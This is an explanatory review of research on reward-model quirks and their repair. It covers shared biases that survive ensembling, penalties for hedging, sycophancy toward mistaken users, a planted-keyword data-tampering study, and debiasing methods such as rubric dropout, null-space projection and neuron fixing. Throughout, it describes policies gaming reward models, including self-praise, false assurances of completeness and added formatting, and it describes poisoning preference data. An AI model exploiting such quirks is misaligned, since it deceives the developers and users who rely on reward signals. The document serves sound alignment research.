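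The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. For assistant replies, the largest ones agreed with the human label 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between models. But the models often disagreed about which of 16 new responses was best. The table shows how often two models picked the same response, with ranges covering the three model sizes. Two models picking at random would agree 6% of the time.

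| Task | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 39–45% | 57–70% |
| Assistant replies | 41–44% | 55–62% |

Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been near-ties, but the scores suggest that many were not. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with different pretraining seeds gave the same picks an average of 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement showed up only in the scores of the model that picked them.

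Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal these differences because the test responses resemble the training data, while optimization pushes the policy toward responses that don't. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the reward models' rankings agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more than models with different ones, so some of a reward model's quirks must originate before it is trained on preference data.

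### Habits that several models rewarded

Most of the models shared other preferences. For assistant replies, the researchers trained policies against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and against an ensemble that averaged their scores. With three of the five models, and with the ensemble, about 50% of replies ended up containing a list. In the preference data, roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained one.

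The labels may still have contained a preference too small to notice. If the starting policy used lists in about 8% of replies, its odds of using one would have to rise 11.5-fold to reach 50%. With the KL coefficient of 0.05, the earlier formula gives a required bonus of about 0.12, which corresponds to labellers choosing the version with a list 53% of the time. Lists would then appear in about 8.4% of preferred replies and 7.6% of rejected ones, and both figures round to 8%.

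The other tasks produced shared habits too. With the ensemble, Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers under every member of the ensemble, perhaps because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. Nobody asked readers about the lists, so they are a shared preference that the policies adopted, not an established quirk.

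Averaging fails to prevent such habits for a simple reason. Each model's score can be divided into three parts:

> score from model m = true quality + shared error + private error of model m

The average keeps the shared error in full, while the private errors partly cancel. Suppose five reward models give these invented bonuses to two features:

| Feature | Bonus from each of the five models | Average |
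|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Certainly" | +0.9, −0.4, +0.1, −0.5, −0.1 | 0 |
| Using a list | +0.5, +0.6, +0.4, +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5 |

With β = 0.1, optimizing against the first model alone would raise "Certainly" from 2% of responses to over 99%, while optimizing against the average would leave it at 2%. Lists would rise from 2% to 75% under the average, and to between 53% and 89% under the individual models. In practice, errors specific to one model rarely cancel this completely. If they are independent and similar in size, averaging five models reduces the typical error to about 45% of its original size.

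Eisenstein and colleagues also tried combining the reward models' scores by taking the median, the lowest score, and the average minus the standard deviation. These methods guard against disagreement between the models, but the models don't disagree about a feature they all reward. The researchers suggest that policies move toward outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models make the same mistake with equal confidence.

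Ensembles did help overall. When reward models with 3 billion parameters selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the selected summary beat an ordinary one in 85.3% of comparisons with a single model, 87.3% with five models that shared a pretraining seed, and 90.0% with five that had different pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors.

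### Five newer models compared

Developers rarely have 25 versions of one reward model, but they can compare published ones. Fein and colleagues measured five. Three belong to Skywork's V2 series, the family that Wang and colleagues audited for quirks. These three share a training pipeline but start from different base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa that scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, while the others score between 69.8% and 89.4%.

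Each school mathematics problem in the length test has a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. The first two columns of the table show how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The third shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, over four sets of questions, when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The last shows how often the model sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer, on questions it otherwise got right.

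| Reward model | Correct, concise | Correct, padded | Loss from hedging | Sides with wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Allen, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

Padding helped the correct answer with DeBERTa and hurt it with the other four models. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers overcorrecting when they curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for length. This is plausible, but the penalty may be specific to padded mathematics. When the researchers had each model score 64 ordinary responses to each of a set of general instructions, longer responses tended to score slightly higher with all three Skywork models, with correlations between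 0.07 and 0.13.

The bias against hedging is more consistent, since all five models lost accuracy. On mathematics questions, the Skywork model based on Llama preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the blunt version only 0.7% of the time, and even DeBERTa only 26.7%, although a reader would presumably want the warning. The one exception was the Allen model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with unusually plausible wrong answers.

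The models also respond differently to the order of answers in a multiple-choice question. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four tended to favour the first. For the three Skywork models, the order mattered little on a broad test of academic knowledge but more on mathematics.

These five models allow a rough comparison of the effects of base model and training. The Allen model and one Skywork model share a base, but the Allen model lost 25 points to padding while the Skywork model lost 7.5, and the Allen model favored mistaken users' views nearly twice as often. The two larger Skywork models have different bases but are closer to each other on both measures, so training seems to matter more than the base here. However, each model comes from a single training run, and the T5 experiment shows how much models can differ when only the seed changes.

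### A taste for particular writing styles

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of particular language models. For each response, they calculated how predictable it was to one language model compared with nine others:

> relative fit to model m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other nine

For instance, a response has a high relative fit to Qwen2.5-7B if that model would be unusually likely to write it. The researchers then correlated relative fit with reward over 4,800 responses from 24 language models. A positive number in the table means the reward model tended to give higher scores to that style.

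| Style of | Allen, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Qwen3-8B | Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 2's style lowered scores from the Skywork models but raised them from DeBERTa. Most of these effects are small. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in how the responses rank.

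Results from Fein and colleagues give little support to the idea that reward models differ because each prefers the style of its own base model, although they cite earlier work by Malik and colleagues that found a slight preference of this kind. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1's. The one built on Qwen3-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with its own base model's style.

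Fein and colleagues suggest instead that reward models favour styles that appeared in their training data. This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, because the DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024. A simpler possibility is that Qwen2.5-7B assigns relatively high probability to good answers, in which case even a perfect reward model would show the correlation. To separate style from quality, the researchers could rewrite answers in different models' styles and check that the content stayed the same.

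### Favourite and least favourite words

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* compared ten open reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, by having each score every token as a one-word answer. Two models from the same developer ranked different words highest when the question was what the greatest thing ever is. The one based on Gemma 2 ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. The one based on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top.

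The bottom of the rankings differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. The researchers interpret this as a sign that one model was trained mainly to avoid harm and the other to be helpful. Both models also scored some words for minority groups very low, probably because these words appeared more often in rejected responses.

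The rankings from all ten models were positively correlated, but to very different degrees. To explain the variation, the researchers checked whether pairs of models with similar rankings also shared a base model or developer, or were close in size or RewardBench leaderboard position. Leaderboard position explained most of the variation. Sharing a base model explained a little more, and the researchers conclude from this that reward models inherit biases from their base models.

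The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The effect of the base model was not significant at the usual 5% level when all four factors were included. The ten models also form only 45 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in nine of them.

Reward models may share a preference for common words. More frequent English words scored higher with all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, with eight for "greatest" and with seven for "worst". But positive words are also more common in English. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A preference for common words could raise the scores of stock phrases, but the test used one-word answers, which are poor evidence of what earns reward in a full response.

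### The keyword test

All these comparisons involve models that differ in several ways at once. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, come closer to a controlled test because they built the bias into the training data. They trained a policy to answer certain prompts with either good responses that kept mentioning "AI" or poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's responses, and the best and worst response to each prompt became a training pair. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%.

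To test what reward models learned from this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write a counterfactual pair for each of 1,000 new prompts, with one version repeatedly mentioning "AI". The last column of the table shows the average score gap between the two versions. These gaps are not comparable across all rows because each model has its own scale.

| Reward model | Trained on the tampered data | Preferred the keyword version | Average bonus for the keyword |
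|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 76.9% | +0.61 |
| InfoRM | Yes | 87.0% | +0.60 |
| WARM | Yes | 96.8% | +0.64 |
| RRM | Yes, with added pairs | 62.6% | +0.27 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 24.2% | −4.52 |
| SARM | No | 13.8% | −0.03 |
| URM | No | 12.9% | −1.57 |
| QRM | No | 30.3% | −0.36 |

InfoRM, WARM and RRM are methods meant to make reward models more robust. Comparing them with the four models that penalized the keyword does not show that they made the problem worse, because those four were not trained on the tampered data. The fair comparison for WARM is with the standard model, where the gap is 96.8% to 76.9%.

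WARM averages the weights of several reward models that start from the same copy but train with different settings. Its bonus for the keyword was almost the same as the standard model's, but its scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.97 instead of 1.68. Averaging would be expected to shrink the individual models' random differences but keep the error they share, a preference learned from the data, so the keyword version wins more consistently. Hahm and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it doesn't require a flaw specific to WARM.

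The standard model's preference is also the opposite of its teacher's. In a similar test, the teacher, GPT-4.1, preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of pairs. It had ranked the keyword responses higher in the training data because they were better answers, but the labels couldn't include that reason.

### Sorting the causes

The evidence for each possible cause varies in strength.

| Possible cause | Best comparison so far | What it establishes |
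|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | T5 models that differ only in their seeds | The seed alone changes which responses win |
| Choice of base model | Skywork models with a shared pipeline; token rankings | Suggestive, since few models and single runs |
| Preference data | Experiments that add or alter labelled pairs | Data can create or weaken a preference |
| Training method | Several methods on the tampered data | Methods differ, but only for one planted bias |
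| Scoring one response or comparing two | Existing models tested on the same pairs | Inferred only |

The evidence is strongest for preference data because several teams have changed it deliberately. As described earlier, small sets of planted pairs created a bias towards bold text, and added pairs reduced the bias towards jargon. As a control, Hahm and colleagues trained the policy so that responses with and without the keyword were about equally good, and best-of-n selection no longer made the keyword more common. When they mixed tampered pairs into ordinary preference data, 5% was enough to produce the effect.

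The same data can also affect different base models. Hahm and colleagues trained new reward models from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on the tampered pairs, then trained ordinary policies against them. The share of responses with the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The policies also had different base models, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the Llama reward model learned a weaker preference or the Llama policy was slower to exploit it.

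The clearest comparison of training methods is between the standard reward model and DPO. A policy trained with DPO implies a score for every response, and on the same tampered data that score was higher for the keyword version in 74.4% of pairs, close to the standard model's 76.9%. RRM's lower figure is harder to interpret because RRM adds new pairs to the training data, so the data changed as well as the method.

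The least tested cause of these differences is whether a model scores one response or compares two. The earlier emoji results are consistent with it, but those models were also trained on different data. In the keyword test, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and the four outside reward models scored each response separately, yet all five mostly preferred the version without the keyword. A proper test would require training one base model twice on the same dataset, once to score single responses and once to compare pairs.

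### From one model to another

If a quirk came from the preference data, another reward model trained on the same data will probably have it, even with a different base model. Developers often reuse the same open datasets, so such a quirk could affect many models. There is little reason to expect a quirk in other models if it came from one model's pretraining or random seed. Two models having the same leaderboard position doesn't show whether they share a quirk.

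An auditor usually doesn't know where a quirk came from. Nobody has explained why the Skywork model gives a bonus for triple spaces, for example, so an auditor has no good basis for predicting whether the Allen model does too. A quirk found in several models with different data and base models is more likely to appear in others. It is therefore reasonable to guess that an untested reward model is biased against hedged answers, though the loss in accuracy ranged from 9 to 31 points in the five models measured.

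Quirks found in an older reward model also may not carry over to newer ones. Someone who had audited only the DeBERTa model would have predicted that padding helps and that the last option has an advantage, and both predictions would have been wrong for all four newer models.

A developer can often test whether a second reward model shares a known quirk instead of predicting it. Counterfactual pairs made for one reward model work just as well with another, and rescoring them takes much less work than searching for quirks from scratch. But rescoring would not reveal the second model's other quirks.

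Even a clean result describes only the reward model, not the policy trained on it. In matched pairs, all four outside reward models scored responses lower when they contained the keyword. Hahm and colleagues then used these models to select the best of up to 16 responses from the tampering policy, and the keyword still became more common in the selected responses as the number of candidates grew. The Skywork model gave that policy's responses an average score of −6.3 with the keyword and −37.4 without it, because the ones without it were otherwise much worse.

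## Removing quirks and what the removal leaves behind

Counterfactual pairs can reveal a quirk in a reward model, but the developer still has to address it. If one reward clearly causes the quirk, the developer can delete that reward, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the Nerdy reward and also filtered creature words from its data. More often, the quirk comes from a reward model or judge that is otherwise useful. The developer can then change the judge's criteria or edit the reward model's internal activity while it scores.

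Such repairs face three objections: they handle only quirks that somebody has named, the policy may switch to another habit that still earns reward, and the repair may penalize legitimate uses, such as an apology for a real mistake. Higher reward-model accuracy isn't enough to resolve these objections, because the test is how a policy behaves after training on the repaired reward. Only some of the experiments trained a policy this way.

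### Rules against praise and self-praise

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, Kimi K2 judges its own responses during training, comparing them in pairs against several sets of written criteria. *Kimi K2* (2025), by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, gives two "prescriptive" criteria meant to eliminate reward hacking. One is that responses "must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question". The other targets any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request.

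The rule against self-justification bans vouching for one's own answer, a trick that earned full marks for a missing derivation in the experiments on science questions. Describing the content is still allowed, so "The next section covers side effects" would presumably pass, while "This fully answers your question" would not. A judge can apply both rules without knowing the subject.

The rule against praise applies only to the start of a response, so a policy could move the compliment to the second sentence. A broader criterion against unwarranted flattery partly prevents this. But unless the developers make the criteria mandatory, the judge may weigh them against its own preferences, and a response that breaks a rule could still win.

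The Kimi Team acknowledges that its criteria may have the side effect of favouring confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, and says that its prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Neither of the two printed rules mentions hedging, so the judge may be treating a hedge as a comment on the response's quality. Either way, the rules disfavour hedged answers, and Fein and colleagues found a similar bias in all five of their reward models. A rule meant to remove empty self-assessment can therefore also remove useful warnings that an answer may be wrong.

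The Kimi Team doesn't compare the model with one trained without these rules. Their effect on the policy, good or bad, is therefore unshown.

### Negative criteria and random omission

Other developers add penalties to ordinary rubrics. Yang and colleagues describe RIFL, a method that appends a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. They object to the effort of writing these criteria. Each newly discovered habit needs another criterion, worded so that the judge recognizes the habit without penalizing similar but useful sentences.

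Setting the size of the penalty is also difficult. In the earlier example about the pH of water, a false assurance of completeness raised a response from 10 to 23 points out of 23 with a judge that accepted it. A 5-point penalty would lower the score to 18, still far above 10. The penalty would have to exceed 13 points for the assurance to lower the response's score. On another prompt, the same assurance might add only 2 points, so a penalty large enough for every rubric could outweigh most of the content in some of them.

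Yang and colleagues' own method, Rubric Dropout, doesn't require a list of faults. At each training step, it ignores a random selection of about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria and computes the reward from the rest, so a phrase that satisfies one criterion no longer earns reward at every step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

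Yang and colleagues trained policies with and without dropout and tracked the stronger judge's scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the fall of about 22 points described earlier shrank to 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. On medical questions, the average score late in training was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with 50%. For the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), 50% dropout made no difference to the late medical score.

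Dropout slows the exploitation without removing the incentive for it. In Yang and colleagues' derivation, dropout changes only the scale of one response's expected advantage over another, and the training algorithm standardizes that scale anyway. Dropout mainly adds noise to updates that depend on a single criterion. If "well organized" appears in every rubric, a tidy but empty summary still earns reward on average.

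Redundant criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time, so the policy usually still gets some reward for the summary. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a block, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

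Like averaging several reward models, dropout doesn't require anyone to know which habits to look for. It also penalizes nothing, so it is unlikely to discourage the model from apologizing when it should. However, it can't target a habit that someone has already found.

### Subtracting a direction

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues edit the list just before the final step, using a method called null-space projection:

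1. Collect hidden states for responses with a feature and for matched responses without it. For hedging, these were the same answers with and without the uncertain opening described earlier.
2. Average each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents the feature.
3. For a new response with hidden state h, measure how far h extends along p and subtract that component.
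4. Compute the score from the edited hidden state.

The edit in step 3 is

> h_new = h − α(p · h)p

where p · h is the sum of the products of matching entries in p and h. Setting α to 1 removes the component completely.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the score is the first plus half the second. The feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). A response with the feature has hidden state (2.0, 1.0) and scores 2.5, while the same response without it has (1.4, 0.2) and scores 1.5. Their components along the feature's direction are 2.0 and 1.0. Subtracting these components leaves both hidden states at (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.5, so the feature no longer adds 1.0 to the score.

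Most reward models end with a weighted sum like this one. In these models, the projection makes the average score gap between the two groups of examples exactly zero, whatever caused the gap, so a fair test needs new examples. If the feature was useful in some of the original examples, the projection removes the credit for that too.

Fein and colleagues found that projection reduced biases involving length, hedging and answer order, although the reduction for answer order was significant in only three of the five models. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and reward for the older DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

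For the Skywork model based on Llama, the same correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Fein and colleagues had found the length direction using mathematics problems, where this model penalized padding, so the repair made it score long answers higher. But on RewardBench 2, the model already tended to score longer responses higher. A correction found on one kind of prompt can therefore worsen the bias on another.

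For general instructions, the researchers found a new length direction from suitable prompts and tested it using best-of-n with 64 candidates per prompt. Across the five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

After the repair, each reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions where it had not. The repair therefore didn't simply replace a bias against hedging with a bias toward it, which is encouraging for legitimate uses of hedging.

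In a related but less reassuring test, Fein and colleagues added a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to each correct answer and checked which label the reward model preferred. They then measured how the preferred confidence level correlated with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one based on Llama. Half-strength projection left the Llama-based model at 0.35. In that model, the direction evidently carried useful information as well as bias, so developers have to tune the projection for each reward model.

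Applying the length, hedging and position repairs together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The loss met the researchers' test of being smaller than 5 percentage points, but that standard is lenient, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

The method did not work well on two other biases. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. They argue that a preference for particular models' writing styles is similarly entangled with content. Both biases may therefore be harder to remove than a fixed phrase.

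Fein and colleagues did not test an apology direction, though one would be easy to construct from replies with and without "I'm sorry". If all the examples came from harmless questions, projecting out that direction might also remove the credit for apologizing after a real mistake. Testing pairs of replies that differ only in the apology, drawn from both situations, would show whether it did.

The researchers did not train any policies on the repaired rewards. Best-of-n shows which existing drafts a repaired model would select, but not how the repair would affect what a policy learns to write.

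### Suppressing formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, make their edit earlier in the network. They use a sparse autoencoder to switch off features that respond to Markdown, the markup used for headings, lists and bold text. To find these features, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and strip the markup to make plain versions. They ranked each feature by

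> average increase in activity with Markdown ÷ (variation in that increase + a small constant)

after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. This favours features that respond strongly and consistently. The method sets the top ten to zero during scoring and reconstructs the network's activity from the rest.

RM-Bench tests this directly. The correct answer has better formatting in the easy portion, both answers have equal formatting in the normal portion, and the wrong answer has better formatting in the hard portion. The table gives average accuracy for six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, calculated from their individual results.

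| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the average Markdown difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Accuracy on the hard portion rose by 7.3 points, while accuracy on the easy portion fell by 5.1. Sun and colleagues interpret the loss as the removal of an unfair shortcut. This is reasonable, but the repaired models now rank some correct, well-formatted answers below wrong ones. People often prefer lists, so a developer may not want to discard all the information that formatting provides.

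A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three portions. The gap between the easy and hard portions narrowed from 41.9 points to 29.5, about 70% of its original size. Some of the remaining gap may come from aspects of style other than Markdown.

The comparison in the last row of the table is too weak to support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that sparse autoencoders are necessary for effective debiasing. Their alternative subtracts the same average difference from every response, including plain ones. Null-space projection subtracts only as much of the direction as each response contains, and Fein and colleagues used it with little loss of accuracy.

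The features also transfer imperfectly between models. When Sun and colleagues applied the features found in a Skywork model to the Tulu 3 reward model, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard portion, where the right answer is the plainer one, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy portion. This suggests that the repair reversed Tulu 3's bias.

In a small experiment, Sun and colleagues added polite wording such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs of mathematics and coding answers. This lowered the accuracy of the Skywork reward model, an earlier version than the one Wang and colleagues audited, from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

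The drop is only nine pairs. Because the polite phrases appeared only in wrong answers, any repair that made politeness count against a response would score well on the test. The test would not show whether the repair also penalized replies where courtesy was appropriate, such as one to an upset customer.

Sun and colleagues measured only reward-model accuracy. They did not show whether a policy trained on the repaired scores would use less Markdown or stop writing "glad to help".

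### What happened after retraining

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) retrained policies after repairing the reward model. Their method, CIRM, covers five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap (the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt).

The researchers used 500 examples to find neurons, the individual units in the network, whose activity rose or fell with the amount of each feature. During scoring, CIRM fixes those neurons at their median values. A comparison of responses x₁ and x₂ becomes

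> r(x₁, m\*) − r(x₂, m\*)

where m\* is the set of fixed values. Both responses then register as typical in these five respects, whatever they contain. The edit affects 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, rising from 89.0% to 89.1% for GRM and from 86.7% to 86.8% for FsfairX. On pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks, FsfairX improved from 71.13% to 72.16%, which is consistent with one more correct answer out of 97.

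To see the effect on policies, Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on these pairs with DPO. They also tried two corrections that address only length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates how reward depends on length and removes that part of the reward. The table shows averages per response for the Gemma 2 9B policy on MT-Bench, a set of test questions. Each bold phrase normally contains two markers.

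| Reward used for training | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,323 | 7.80 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 8.62 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| GRM with CIRM | 1,511 | 7.85 | 0.49 | 20.1 |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| GRM with length estimate removed | 1,446 | 8.40 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 7.85 | 0.24 | 18.6 |
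| FsfairX with CIRM | 1,611 | 7.90 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 1,346 | 6.65 | 0.24 | 15.3 |
| FsfairX with length estimate removed | 1,289 | 6.20 | 0.20 | 14.2 |

CIRM left most of the habits in place. Training on GRM added 6.4 bold markers per response, and CIRM prevented only 1.1 of them. It prevented about an eighth of the growth in length but nearly all of the small increase in paragraph breaks. With FsfairX, it changed almost nothing, perhaps because it edited so few neurons.

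Overlap with the prompt was between 0.27 and 0.30 for every policy, including the one without further training. Overlap is only a rough measure of restating the question, but there is no sign here that training made restatement much more common.

The rise in exclamation marks is the best evidence here that a policy can switch to another habit. When Shinoda and colleagues penalized length in GRM's scores, responses became 22% shorter than with GRM alone, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per response, or from 0.33 to 0.55 per 1,000 characters. The other length repair also raised the average, to 0.62.

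This matches a warning by Lamparth and colleagues, which Fein and colleagues cite, that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others. Undesirable features often occur together and also accompany good answers. Once a reward model gives less weight to length, its scores depend more on other features, which may include a lively tone.

The preference data complicates that explanation. Under ordinary GRM, the preferred response had more exclamation marks than the rejected one in 68% of the pairs where they differed. With the length penalty, the figure fell to 59%, even though the policy trained with the penalty used more exclamation marks. This may be because the preferred responses were now shorter, so they could have more exclamation marks per sentence without having many more in total. The averages are also low enough that a few answers with many exclamation marks could affect them,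 and the same repairs did not increase exclamation marks with FsfairX.

In Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, FsfairX usually scored the response without exclamation marks higher, and training a policy on it cut the number of exclamation marks from 0.42 to 0.24. Whether a policy replaces length with exclamation marks may therefore depend on what else the reward model favours. A developer who corrects one feature should count several others after retraining. An automated search such as RewardExplainer could help find more features to count.

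CIRM caused no such increase in exclamation marks, and the retrained policies mostly did as well as before or better on general benchmarks. For a Llama 3 policy trained with GRM, the repair raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the Gemma policy's rate slipped from 57.2% to 56.6%. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and it strongly favors exclamation marks, so these results are weak evidence of what human readers would prefer.

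None of these tests checks whether the policy still uses a feature when a user wants it. If someone asks for key terms in bold, a reward model with its bold-text neurons fixed may be worse at distinguishing which response complied. Fixing the neurons that respond to "sorry" could cause the same problem with apologies, because the change applies to every response, whether or not the assistant has made a mistake.
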